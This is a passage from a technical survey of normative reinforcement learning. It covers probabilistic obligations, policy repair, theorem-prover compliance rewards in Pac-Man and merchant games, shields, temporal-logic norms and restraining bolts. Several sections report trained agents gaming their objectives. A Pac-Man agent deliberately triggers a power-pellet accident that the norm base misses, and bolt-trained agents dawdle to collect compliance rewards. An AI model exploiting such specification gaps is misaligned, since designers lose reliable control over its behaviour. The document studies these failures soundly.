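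Policy fixes did worse here than in Adam and Eiter's tests, where vegan Pac-Man ate 0.02 ghosts per game in the 20 by 11 maze. The scores here suggest that this experiment used a smaller maze, probably the 5 by 18 one, where Pac-Man can score at most 995 without eating ghosts. Ghosts are harder to avoid in that maze, so the neural network may not be the cause of the worse results.

Training is slower because the solver has to plan while the agent learns. OFTEN-DEEPRL still needs someone to write the model of the game and the norms in answer set programming.

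### Obligations on a whole strategy

Policy fixes try to rule out every possible violation in the next few moves. In some environments no course of action is entirely safe, and a limit on the probability of a violation over the whole journey makes more sense. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. The shortest route passes over a playground. Each move succeeds with a probability of 70%, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. In simplified notation, the norm is

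O( P ≥ 0.75 [never playground] )

or "the drone ought to ensure that, with a probability of at least 0.75, it never flies over the playground". The part inside the obligation is a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for statements about how likely a course of events is.

The obligation is written in Expected Act Utilitarian logic, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced in 2022. This logic builds on "stit" logic, short for "sees to it that", which represents the future as a tree with a branch for every way events could unfold. An action keeps some branches open and closes others. The agent sees to it that A if A holds on every branch its action leaves open.

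To define what the agent ought to do, the logic gives each branch a value and each action K a quality:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × max Q(K′)

The sum is over the situations m′ to which K may lead, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available there. This is the same idea as a Q-value. An action is optimal if no other has a higher quality, and the agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

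Suppose an agent can go left, which is worth 7.5, or right, after which it must choose between up, worth 7, and down, worth 6.8. Going right is therefore worth 7, so going left is optimal. Now suppose that going up is worth 10, which makes going right optimal, and that A holds only if the agent goes right and then up. Under the original definition, A is still not obligatory at the first choice, because the agent could go down after going right. The 2024 version adds strategic obligations, which are defined by assuming that the agent will keep acting optimally. Something is strategically obligatory if every optimal strategy guarantees it, so A is strategically obligatory here.

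These obligations come from the reward, so an agent that maximises its reward meets all of them by definition. If the reward is the game score, and the best strategy makes it likely that Pac-Man eats a ghost, then Pac-Man is obliged to make that likely. Checking such an obligation therefore tests whether the designer chose rewards that lead to the intended behaviour, not whether that behaviour is right.

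### Checking an obligation

To check a strategic obligation, the program first computes the optimal policy. It then deletes every action the policy doesn't take, leaving a Markov chain, a process with probabilities but no choices. Finally, a program called Storm checks whether the chain satisfies the PCTL formula.

If several policies are optimal, the checker picks one, although the definition refers to all of them. If the drone had two equally good routes and only one avoided the playground, the checker could pick that route and confirm an obligation that doesn't hold. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention that one could extend the checker to cover every optimal policy.

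Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor, using a model of a cart balancing a pole with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. The model was an approximation built from recorded runs, so a positive result applies to the real system only as far as the approximation is accurate.

The checker can also handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. In one test, the drone ought to move to a checkpoint but the wind blows it north. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced this move and then confirmed that, from the new position, the drone ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6.

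### Changing the policy

When the optimal policy fails the check, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep the reward unchanged and impose the PCTL formula directly on the policy. The drone's policy consists of 64 probabilities, one for each of four actions in 16 cells. The program calculates how a small change to each probability would affect the expected reward and the probability of avoiding the playground, and then has to trade the two off.

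Without the norm, the best policy has an expected reward of 142. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first tried blending this policy with the one that avoids the playground most reliably. No blend that met the 0.75 threshold earned more than the most cautious policy alone. They then tried changing the policy in the average of the two directions. This raised the probability of avoiding the playground to almost 1 but lowered the reward to below 110.

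An alternating method worked best. It improves safety when the policy is below the threshold and reward when it is above. The reward settled at almost 120, and the probability of avoiding the playground stayed around 0.75. The drone therefore takes nearly all the risk the norm allows, and flies over the playground on about a quarter of its trips. Anyone setting the threshold can expect this, because extra caution reduces the reward.

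In another experiment, the agent did not know the rewards in advance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random grids with coins worth 5 points each, and obliged the agent to have a probability above 0.75 of avoiding every coin. A shield blocked forbidden moves while the agent explored. When the agent was trained only to increase its reward, its moves complied while the shield was on, but its probability of complying without the shield would have averaged less than 0.2. With the alternating method, this probability rose during training but levelled off somewhat below the threshold, which the paper gives as 0.75 in one place and 0.70 in another.

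The repaired policy has no memory, so it handles conditional norms poorly. Suppose the drone may fly over the playground only if it first visits a checkpoint where someone inspects its cargo. The sensible plan is to visit the checkpoint and then take the short route, but the policy must choose the same way in a given cell whether or not the cargo has been inspected. The best policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40, while avoiding the playground earned almost 120, so the permission was useless.

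### Improving a policy without breaking the norm

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start with a compliant policy, the one most likely to satisfy the PCTL formula, and look for policies with higher reward. Their algorithm visits each state in turn and calculates, for every available action, how likely the agent is to satisfy the formula if it takes that action. It discards actions that fall below the norm's threshold and switches to the best remaining action if that increases the reward. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

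Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that the final policy complies and that no single permitted change would improve it. But the algorithm as printed doesn't guarantee compliance, because it applies the threshold at the state where the action changes, while the norm concerns the probability measured from the start.

For example, suppose an agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.4. From the start state, it has a 50% chance of arriving at a junction and a 50% chance of ending up in a dead end. At the junction, a safe action always reaches the target, so the overall probability is 0.5 and the agent complies. A more rewarding action reaches the target 40% of the time. The algorithm accepts this action because 0.4 meets the threshold, but the probability from the start state is now only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Rechecking the formula from the start state before accepting each change would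 prevent this. In the experiments, Makarova and Abbas did check the final policies.

The experiments used two decision processes with four and six states, small enough to find the best compliant policy by trying every policy. In the smaller one, the agent had to reach a certain state with a probability of at least 0.4. The algorithm raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, the highest possible for a compliant policy.

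In the larger one, a robot on a grid had to reach a certain cell with a probability of at least 0.3. The algorithm got stuck at a value of 26.03, a third of the possible 78.71. The starting policy, with a value of 14.64, differed from the best one in only one state. But the algorithm checked another state first, where a different change also helped, and after that it never reached the best policy.

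Occasional random changes can help the algorithm escape. With a stricter norm on the same grid, which required the robot to have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard, up to 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. Too much randomness kept the policy from settling. Since most runs failed to find the best policy with only six states, the algorithm would probably do poorly in a game as large as Pac-Man.

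### What the methods need, and which norms they miss

| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Norms it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL | Every possible outcome of each move, without probabilities | Duties to achieve something by a deadline |
| Repair by gradients (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas) | Every outcome with its probability; the agent can discover the rewards | Most duties that go beyond avoiding something; permissions that depend on earlier events |
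| Constrained policy improvement (Makarova and Abbas) | Every outcome with its probability, and the rewards | Conflicting norms |

Of these methods, policy fixes require the least information about the environment. A designer can usually list the cells a ghost might move to, and the window keeps the model small however large the maze is. The methods based on PCTL need a probability for every transition between complete states. A full Pac-Man maze has far too many states for that, so someone would first have to build a reliable approximation.

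In return, with probabilities a norm can treat a remote risk differently from a likely one. The drone's norm sets an explicit limit, while a policy fix treats both risks alike. PCTL also covers the whole journey rather than only the next k steps, as a policy fix does. This short horizon is one reason policy fixes have trouble with deadlines. A merchant who must reach the market by sunset breaks no norm until the sun goes down, so a planner that looks six steps ahead would notice the problem only six steps before sunset, when the market might be twenty steps away.

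None of these experiments repaired a policy under a contrary-to-duty obligation. The drone test only checked that such an obligation held. Adam and Eiter argue that answer set programming is well suited to such norms, but they tested only simple bans and the router's two storage rules. Schmitt took up these harder cases in a TU Wien thesis, *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (2025). The thesis combines Q-learning with the planner Telingo, a version of answer set programming made for reasoning about time, in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses slippery ice. Adam and Eiter had decided against Telingo because their check against every possible frog path requires drawing conclusions about earlier steps from later ones, which Telingo cannot do.

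## Training with a theorem prover that reports violations

Planning around a norm needs a model of what each move may lead to. An agent can also learn to plan around norms by trial and error if something reports its violations during training. The normative supervisor can report them without such a model.

### Filtering during training

Neufeld first tried leaving the filter on while the agent learned, in the small maze with one ghost and 11 pellets. In 1,000 test games under the vegan norm with the filter off, the agent won 54.8% and ate 478 ghosts. It had never tried the forbidden moves during training, so their Q-values had stayed at their initial value of zero. Whenever every permitted move had a negative Q-value, a forbidden move therefore had the highest Q-value.

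With the filter on, the agent won 80.5% of its games but still ate 138 ghosts, and the supervisor reported no violations. The agent had learned to cause the power-pellet accident on purpose, because the norm base didn't cover it and each success earned 200 points. When Neufeld also banned the power pellet's cell, the agent ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games. Training with the filter can therefore work, but the agent will learn to exploit gaps in the norms as readily as it learns any other way to score.

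### A second reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld proposed norm-guided reinforcement learning, which leaves every move available and adds a second reward:

R_N(s, a) = p if SPINdle proves that a is forbidden in s, and 0 otherwise

Here p is a fixed negative number. After each move, the agent receives the usual game reward and this compliance reward, and it learns a separate Q-value from each. Q_x(s, a) estimates future points, and Q_N(s, a) estimates future penalties. Q_N is never above zero, and it is zero only if the agent predicts no further violations.

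The agent now needs a way to choose a move from two numbers. One is a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = Q_x(s, a) + w Q_N(s, a)

where the weight w sets how many points a unit of penalty is worth. Another is a lexicographic ordering, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* implements with a method called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The agent keeps only the moves with the highest Q_N and picks the one with the highest Q_x among them. It never accepts a greater expected penalty for the sake of points.

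### Does the size of the penalty matter?

Neufeld proves that the size of p does not affect which policies comply best. A policy's value under the compliance reward is p times its expected number of violating moves, with later moves discounted. Suppose this discounted number is 0.2 for one policy and 0.5 for another. Their values are −0.2 and −0.5 with p = −1, and −20 and −50 with p = −100, so the first policy is better in both cases.

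The size of the penalty p doesn't matter under the lexicographic ordering, because the agent only compares Q_N-values with each other. It does matter in a weighted sum, where Q_N-values are weighed against points. Suppose that with p = −1, moving north has a Q_x of 60 and a Q_N of −1, while moving east has 31 and 0. The agent goes east only if the weight w is greater than 29. With p = −100, north's Q_N is −100 and any w above 0.29 is enough. The agent's choice therefore depends on the product of the weight and the penalty, which someone still has to make large enough.

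Neufeld relies on a 2021 result by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who proved that a suitable weight exists and gave a method for finding it. For the weighted sum, the paper's claim that the method works with any size of punishment therefore holds only if the designer adjusts the weight to match. In later work, Neufeld and colleagues calculate such weights for several norms at once.

The proof is also about the best possible policy and doesn't show how close an agent will get to it after a given amount of training.

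### Benevolent Pac-Man

Neufeld tested the method with the "benevolent" norm base, which only indirectly bans eating ghosts. Each agent trained on 9,000 games in the small maze and then played 1,000 more.

| Training | Live filter | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Game reward only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
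| Both rewards | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Both rewards | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The weighted sum and the lexicographic ordering gave identical results, so the table has one row for both. Both methods had converged on the same policy. Since the ghost moves at random, the scores could match exactly only if both agents also faced the same sequence of random moves.

The filter alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but ruined its play. Training with both rewards cut ghost-eating by five sixths and improved the win rate. Adding the filter during play left only one ghost eaten, in another power-pellet accident. This agent could have exploited that gap too, since the supervisor doesn't penalise it. Neufeld doesn't say why it didn't, but it's possibly because a failed attempt leaves Pac-Man next to a scared ghost, where a penalty is likely.

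The agent ate 142 ghosts without the filter, which is harder to reconcile with the theory, under which the agent should learn the most compliant policy possible. It probably had too little training. Q_N starts at zero, its highest possible value, so a move the agent has never tried is rated as perfectly compliant.

When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the agent trained on both rewards performed the same as the ordinary agent, winning 68.5% of games and eating 0.851 ghosts per game. The designer only had to change one norm, not the reward function.

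### Standing still in the larger maze

In the maze with 97 pellets, the agent has to compute both Q-values from a few features. The weighted sum worked well after 300 training games. Without the filter, the agent won 91.9% of its games, averaged 1228.40 points and ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games. An ordinary agent with the filter ate 43 ghosts, and an agent with both the second reward and the filter ate 21. The difference between 34 and 43 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 21 and 43 probably isn't.

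Under the lexicographic ordering, Pac-Man never left its starting position. Standing still carried no risk of eating a ghost, and no number of points could make up for even a tiny risk. The game reward affects the choice only when several moves tie for the highest Q_N. Exact ties are common when values are stored in a table, because many moves have a Q_N of exactly zero. They are rare when values are computed from features, so small errors in the estimates can decide every move. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* later tested a modified "δ-lexicographic" ordering against the ordinary one in a taxi game.

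Another problem was that the permission to eat blue ghosts had no effect at first. The features counted nearby ghosts without regard to colour, so the agent could not learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently, even though the prover distinguished between them. With separate features for each colour, the agent ate 813 blue ghosts in 1,000 games, which was permitted, and 20 orange ones, which was not. The ordinary agent with the filter ate no orange ghosts under the same norms.

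### When every option breaks a norm

The compliance reward only indicates whether the agent complied, so it cannot capture contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld demonstrated this with the "pacifist" merchant, which must avoid dangerous areas but, if attacked in one, must negotiate by unloading its goods. On the map, the merchant has to cross one dangerous area and can avoid a second.

The trained merchant correctly avoided the second area but fought in the first. Being in the first area already violated a norm, so fighting and unloading brought the same penalty, and the merchant chose between them based on the game reward. Fighting was the better choice by that measure because it let the merchant keep its goods.

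The live filter avoids this problem because its lesser-evil step compares the available violations. An obvious remedy during training is to penalize worse violations more heavily, but Neufeld was reluctant to go back to choosing penalty sizes, because their effects are hard to predict in a complicated norm base.

### Counting violations

Neufeld's 2024 solution keeps the yes-or-no penalty and adds a count:

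VC(s, a) = the number of statements that are obligatory but that SPINdle cannot prove to hold when the agent takes action a in state s

The agent stores this number for each state and action it tries. The same run of SPINdle supplies both the penalty and the count, so counting adds no further calls to the prover. To choose a move, the agent

1. keeps the moves with the highest Q_N,
2. of these, keeps the moves with the lowest count,
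3. of these, takes the move with the highest Q_x.

Suppose bandits are attacking the merchant, there is no more danger ahead, and γ is 0.9. The Q_x-values below are made up.

| Move | Q_N | Count | Obligations not met | Q_x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | −1 | 2 | Stay out of danger; negotiate | 50 |
| Unload | −1 | 1 | Stay out of danger | 20 |
| Try to escape | −1.9 | 2 | Stay out of danger; negotiate | 45 |

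Trying to escape fails, so the merchant is still in danger on the next turn and incurs another penalty, which gives trying to escape a Q_N of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The first step rules out trying to escape and the second rules out fighting, so the merchant unloads, whereas without the count it would have fought.

In Neufeld's experiment, the merchant unloaded and still avoided the second dangerous area. On another map, which had four dangerous areas, avoiding the second meant crossing two more later. There the merchant entered the second area voluntarily and unloaded whenever it was attacked. A filter that looks one move ahead would have kept it out of that area and caused more violations.

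This behaviour comes from giving Q_N priority over the violation count. Neufeld proves that the resulting policy minimises the "expected non-compliance count", but the quantity in the proof is the discounted number of moves that break at least one norm, regardless of how many norms each move breaks. The violation count only compares moves available now, so the agent cannot use it to avoid a worse breach later. If two routes each lead to one non-compliant move at the same distance, the agent takes whichever route earns more reward, even if that move breaks one norm on the first route and three on the second.

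Discounting can also favour delaying violations. With γ = 0.9, two violating moves seven steps away count as 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, which is less than one violating move now. An agent might therefore avoid one violation now but commit two later, which the four-danger test was meant to show it would not do.

### Putting the count into the reward

Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the number of violations itself the compliance reward:

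R_N(s, a) = −(number of violations)

The agent again gives this reward priority over the game. It now adds up violations over the whole journey, so it would prefer the route with one broken norm to the route with three. Because this reward comes first, multiplying all the penalties by the same number still doesn't change the agent's choices. The relative sizes of the penalties do matter, and here every violation carries the same penalty. Schiehl suggests weighting norms by importance as a next step.

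Schiehl also changed how the agent estimates points. An ordinary Q-learning update computes Q_x as if the agent will take the highest-scoring move next, even if that move is eating a ghost. Schiehl's update uses only moves that the compliance ranking allows, so the estimate reflects what the agent will do.

Schiehl added a tolerance so that tiny differences in Q_N would not determine the choice of move. Moves whose Q_N is close enough to the best one count as tied. This made the ranking usable with neural networks. Schiehl trained five copies of each agent on 19,000 games in the small maze and tested each copy on 1,000 games. The table gives the averages.

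| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Time for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, game reward only | 81.8% | 525.70 | 586.2 | 214 s |
| Table, compliance first | 95.5% | 556.00 | 37.4 | 971 s |
| Neural network, game reward only | 94.5% | 734.62 | 993.2 | 2,392 s |
| Neural network, compliance first | 95.0% | 545.49 | 1.2 | 28,071 s |

Without a filter, the network that put compliance first almost stopped eating ghosts. Four of its five copies ate none, and the fifth ate six. Their win rates varied more, from 87.4% to 100%.

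The results for the table support the idea that Neufeld's agent needed more practice. After 9,000 training games, Schiehl's version ate 118 ghosts, not clearly different from Neufeld's 142. After 19,000, it ate an average of 37. It won only 38% of the games in which it ate a ghost, and Schiehl suggests that it had ended up in situations it had rarely met in training.

It is less clear whether the tolerance solved the problem of standing still, because Schiehl's neural agents had to pick a direction at every step. The tolerance for Q_N also rose from 0.1 to 1 during training. With a penalty of 1 per violation, a tolerance of 1 means a move expected to cause one extra violation can count as tied with a compliant one. The size of the penalty therefore does matter here, since a penalty of 100 would make the same tolerance negligible.

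The method failed in the larger maze. After 9,000 training games, the network that put compliance first won 3% of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. It ate more ghosts as training went on. The rising tolerance may have contributed, although the same schedule did no lasting harm in the small maze. A network trained only on the game reward also did badly, winning 17.1% of its games, so the main problem was probably that neither network had learned to play. With 54,000 training games, the reward-only network won 68.2%. Neufeld's agent, which used a few hand-picked features, had won over 90% after 300 training games.

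Schiehl also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in an "unfair" maze, a corridor of five cells with a ghost at each end and no food. Pac-Man must be benevolent, but if it is not, it must eat the orange ghost. When the agent was free to stop, it stood still and lost every game without eating either ghost, even though eating the orange one would have earned it 200 points. When Schiehl forced it to go east or west, it always went east and ate the orange ghost.

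This is the right behaviour, but the forced choice is weak evidence. A trained agent that ignored the obligation might well have settled on one direction too, with an even chance of it being east. Swapping the ghosts and retraining would have made the test more convincing.

### The cost of asking at every step

A live filter calls the theorem prover throughout play. Norm-guided training calls it during training instead, so the trained agent can act without it. But training may take thousands or millions of games, and it must be repeated whenever a norm changes.

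In Schiehl's small maze, adding the prover and the second objective made training and testing take 4.5 times as long with the table and 12 times as long with the neural network, which took almost eight hours. Both comparisons cover the same number of games, but the extra time was 757 seconds for the table and over 25,000 seconds for the network. The prover alone is unlikely to explain this gap, unless the network's games were much longer. In the larger maze, the network that put compliance first took more than 24 hours.

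Much of this work is repetition, since SPINdle returns the same verdict whenever the facts and the move are the same. Neufeld's normative filter, the table of violation counts computed in advance, avoids this repetition and cut training time by 99.5% in the merchant game. (The paper gives the times in milliseconds, which may be a mistake, since the merchant would then complete a whole journey in about seven microseconds. The percentage is the same whatever the unit.) In Pac-Man, the full table would be too large. Storing each verdict the first time it comes up would avoid computing combinations of facts and moves that never occur, though a large maze would still produce many new combinations.

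Without the supervisor during play, the agent can no longer produce a violation report, because the Q-values do not record which norm a move would break. Neufeld proposes calling the supervisor again whenever the stored count for a chosen move is above zero. This would work for moves the agent tried in training, but an untried move has a count of zero, so the agent would file no report in the unfamiliar situations where violations seem most likely.

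### Deadlines

SPINdle evaluates one state and one move at a time, so the method handles only obligations that apply continuously whenever their condition holds. It cannot handle an obligation with a deadline, such as the merchant's duty to reach the market by sunset.

A designer could work around this case by labelling states as light or dark and forbidding the merchant to be away from the market after dark. The penalty would then spread back through Q_N to the earlier decisions that made the merchant late. But for every norm that depends on where the agent has been, like the drone's permission to cross the playground after an inspection, the designer would have to add that history to the state by hand. Schiehl thought a general solution would need a deontic logic that handles time and is fast enough to run during training. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining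 Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes each violation directly in temporal logic, with a penalty attached, and does not use the prover.

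## Penalising violations described in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes whole sequences of events, so it can express deadlines and other norms that depend on the past. Computer scientists already had good tools for training agents under constraints written in this logic, but they had built them for safety requirements, which an agent must never break. Adapting them to norms took several attempts.

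### Formulas and automata

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Because games end, the work on norms mostly uses LTLf, the version for finite sequences. At every step, a set of labels records what is true, such as "danger" if the merchant is in a dangerous area. The sequence of these sets over a whole game is a trace, and a formula is either true or false of a trace.

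| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ○φ | φ holds at the next step |
| ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| □φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that |

The rule "never in a dangerous area" is □¬danger. To check it during a game, a program translates it into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one set of labels at a time and changes state accordingly. This formula needs only two states:

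| Current state | Next state if the labels lack "danger" | Next state if they include "danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (accepting) | Clean | Breached |
| Breached | Breached | Breached |

The automaton starts in "clean". A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in an accepting state, which is impossible here after a single visit to a dangerous area.

Every LTLf formula has an automaton of this kind, whose current state records everything about the past that still matters for the formula. For example, the drone that may fly over the playground only after an inspection breaks this rule if ¬inspected U playground is true, meaning that it reaches the playground without an earlier inspection. The automaton for this formula has three states: not yet inspected, inspected and violated. A policy that receives the automaton's state as an input can select different actions in the same cell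 before and after the inspection, which the repaired drone policy could not do.

### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used automata to build a filter called a shield. It either gives the agent a list of safe moves to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. The normative supervisor also filters moves, but a shield looks further ahead. A program constructs it before training begins:

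1. It translates the safety requirement into an automaton.
2. It combines this with a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes roughly what the environment can do.
3. It treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment, in which the agent loses if the requirement fails.
4. It computes the winning region, the set of situations from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.

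During play, the shield allows only moves that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could fill the tank. A filter that looked one second ahead would have allowed the agent to open the valve and then been unable to close it in time. The whole game has only 602 states.

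Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield always leaves the agent at least one move and blocks only moves that could lead to a violation under the abstraction. In their experiments, which included a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster.

The proof assumes that the agent starts in the winning region and that the abstraction is correct. As of 2026, shields still typically require knowledge of how the environment behaves wherever safety is at stake. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by letting the transition probabilities vary within a set. Its shield ensures that the agent satisfies an LTL formula with a required probability, even in the worst case within that set.

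A guarantee of this kind can be too strict for a norm. Because the environment counts as an opponent, a shield for vegan Pac-Man would have to assume that the ghosts try to get eaten. If scared ghosts could always force Pac-Man to eat them, the shield would keep Pac-Man away from the power pellets, much like the "cautious" norm base that ruined its game.

### Once the formula is false

A bigger difficulty arises after a violation. Suppose one merchant enters a dangerous area once and hands over its goods to the bandits, while another enters five dangerous areas and fights in all of them. The formula □¬danger is false of both journeys, and the automaton ends both in the same "breached" state. Once a merchant has entered one dangerous area, no later move can make the formula true again, so the formula gives it no reason to prefer one move to another.

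Reading □p as "p is obligatory" doesn't work because, as Neufeld explains, □p implies that p is true now, so a violation would give both p and ¬p. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent is permitted to do anything. Adding a rule for violations wouldn't solve this, because the rule would apply only when "p is always true, and p is false now", which can never hold.

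Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, showed what can go wrong using a fictional privacy act with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

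Suppose an organisation collects personal and medical information without a court order, then destroys the personal information unread. It has a defence for collecting the personal information but not the medical information. About a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, agreed.

Governatori's translation into LTL gives the opposite result. If "always not" expresses a prohibition, "eventually" has to express its absence, which is a weak permission. The ban on medical information becomes

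□¬personal → □¬medical

or "if nobody ever collects personal information, nobody ever collects medical information". The organisation did collect personal information, so the condition is false and the formula no longer bans anything. The illegal act has the same effect as a permission.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lay in this translation, since "permitted" and "will eventually happen" mean different things. They wrote formulas that describe which courses of events comply and which do not. A violation occurs if

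◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy)))

is true. The formula says nothing about permissions, yet it correctly classifies the organisation's conduct as a violation.

Governatori had already conceded that only one formalisation failed, and that someone could derive formulas from a list of acceptable courses of events. But he considered this derivation useless, because they would first have to work out which norms apply and when, and the logic was supposed to do that.

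### Describing compliance instead of obligation

In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni argued in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two sides were discussing different kinds of formula. One kind means "p is obligatory", while the other, a compliance specification, is true of exactly those traces that comply with a norm.

They prove that LTL has no formula of the first kind. Suppose it did, and that the formula were true of every trace that complied with the obligation. Take an obligation that some trace complies with, so the formula is true of that trace. Its negation means "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so the negation is also true of that trace, which is a contradiction.

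The proof works because it requires truth to match compliance for permissions as well as for obligations. A designer who only wants to describe compliant behaviour can drop this requirement. For the norm "p is obligatory when q holds", the compliance specification is □(q → p).

For larger norm bases, Neufeld and colleagues use the prover SPINdle for the reasoning that Governatori said a person would have to do. For every combination of labels, their algorithm uses SPINdle to check whether something obligatory does not hold. It then writes a formula that requires the agent to avoid every combination where this happens. This method accounts for exceptions and constitutive norms, and it only has to run once, before training. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added label. The merchant game in this study has 29 labels, which allow over 500 million combinations, though most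 can never occur.

Bans on actions are also hard to express accurately because the formulas refer only to labels of states. A ban on cutting a tree while carrying wood becomes a ban on being in a cell with a tree and then, one step later, in a cell with cut wood. Cutting the tree produces this sequence, but so does walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already lying on the ground, so the formula also forbids that harmless step.

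### Gentle murder

Contrary-to-duty obligations remained the hardest case. The standard example is Forrester's gentle-murder puzzle, which leads to a contradiction in ordinary deontic logic. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023) sets out the derivation, which in outline runs as follows:

1. Smith must not murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he must murder him gently.
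3. Smith murders Jones.
4. Smith must therefore murder Jones gently.
5. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, and whatever an obligatory act entails is itself obligatory. Smith must therefore murder Jones.
6. This contradicts the obligation not to murder him.

Compliance specifications avoid the contradiction, but one of the norms drops out. If Smith has to comply with both norms, the specification is

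□¬murder ∧ □(murder → gentle)

This is equivalent to □¬murder alone, because the obligation to murder gently never applies if Smith never murders. Neufeld and colleagues call this full compliance. Under weak compliance, a violation is acceptable if Smith fulfils the obligation it triggers. The specification is then just □(murder → gentle), which permits Smith to murder as long as he does it gently.

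Neufeld and colleagues tried both readings on the pacifist merchant, using a map with one dangerous area it must cross and another it can avoid.

| Method | What the merchant does |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | Never leaves home |
| Weak compliance | Goes through both dangerous areas and unloads its goods |
| Normative supervisor | Crosses the unavoidable area, unloads there and avoids the other |

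Only the supervisor produced the intended behaviour. The other two results come from analysis, because the software for building shields was still under development and Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant paths by hand. The formula for weak compliance also has a flaw that does not show up on this map. It defines unloading as having goods now and none at the next step, so a merchant that enters danger without goods breaks the norm whatever it does.

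### The restraining bolt

A single formula for all the norms can only be true or false. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) developed a method that gives each formula its own reward. They named the method after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

A restraining bolt is a set of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each consisting of an LTLf formula and a reward. After every move, each automaton reads the new labels. The agent receives its usual reward plus rᵢ for each automaton that is in an accepting state:

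R′ = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ

The agent's designer and the bolt's designer can describe the same world differently. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt requires it to serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The robot's own description of the world cannot express this rule, because the robot can see where people and objects are but cannot recognise individuals or remember whom it has served.

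To follow the rule, the robot needs some memory of what it has done. The bolt supplies this by adding the current state of each automaton to the robot's input, so that the robot learns over the enlarged state

(q₁, …, qₘ, s)

where s is the ordinary state and qᵢ is the state of the automaton for φᵢ. Ordinary Q-learning works on this enlarged state, because the extra reward no longer depends on any history that the state leaves out. The cost is a larger state space. In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

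De Giacomo and colleagues offer a proof that the agent can learn an optimal policy in this way. One step assumes that the features hidden from the agent do not help predict what happens next, which is not true in general. For example, if the robot cannot tell that a guest is a minor, it learns of its mistake only after serving the beer. The later work on norms avoids this problem because its labels depend only on the agent's own state and action.

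In the experiments, agents learned to clear the bricks in Breakout column by column from left to right. Training lasted five minutes for an agent that could move and shoot, and an hour for one that could only move. De Giacomo and colleagues chose these time limits so that training would always find a policy that obeyed the rule, though not necessarily the best one.

### How a reward for compliance leads to dawdling

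Separate rewards let an agent that breaks one norm still earn the reward for another, which seems to suit contrary-to-duty obligations. But most norms are conditional, and the formula □(q → p) is true as long as q never happens, so the bolt also rewards the agent at every step for complying with a norm that does not yet apply. Neufeld and colleagues found in 2024 that their agents prolonged games to collect more of these rewards, and got stuck going in circles.

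They work through a small example. A merchant is in a dangerous area and will reach a rock after two steps, a tree after four and the market after ten. It earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The norm is that it must not cut wood, and the bolt pays r points for each step at which

□(tree → ¬extract)

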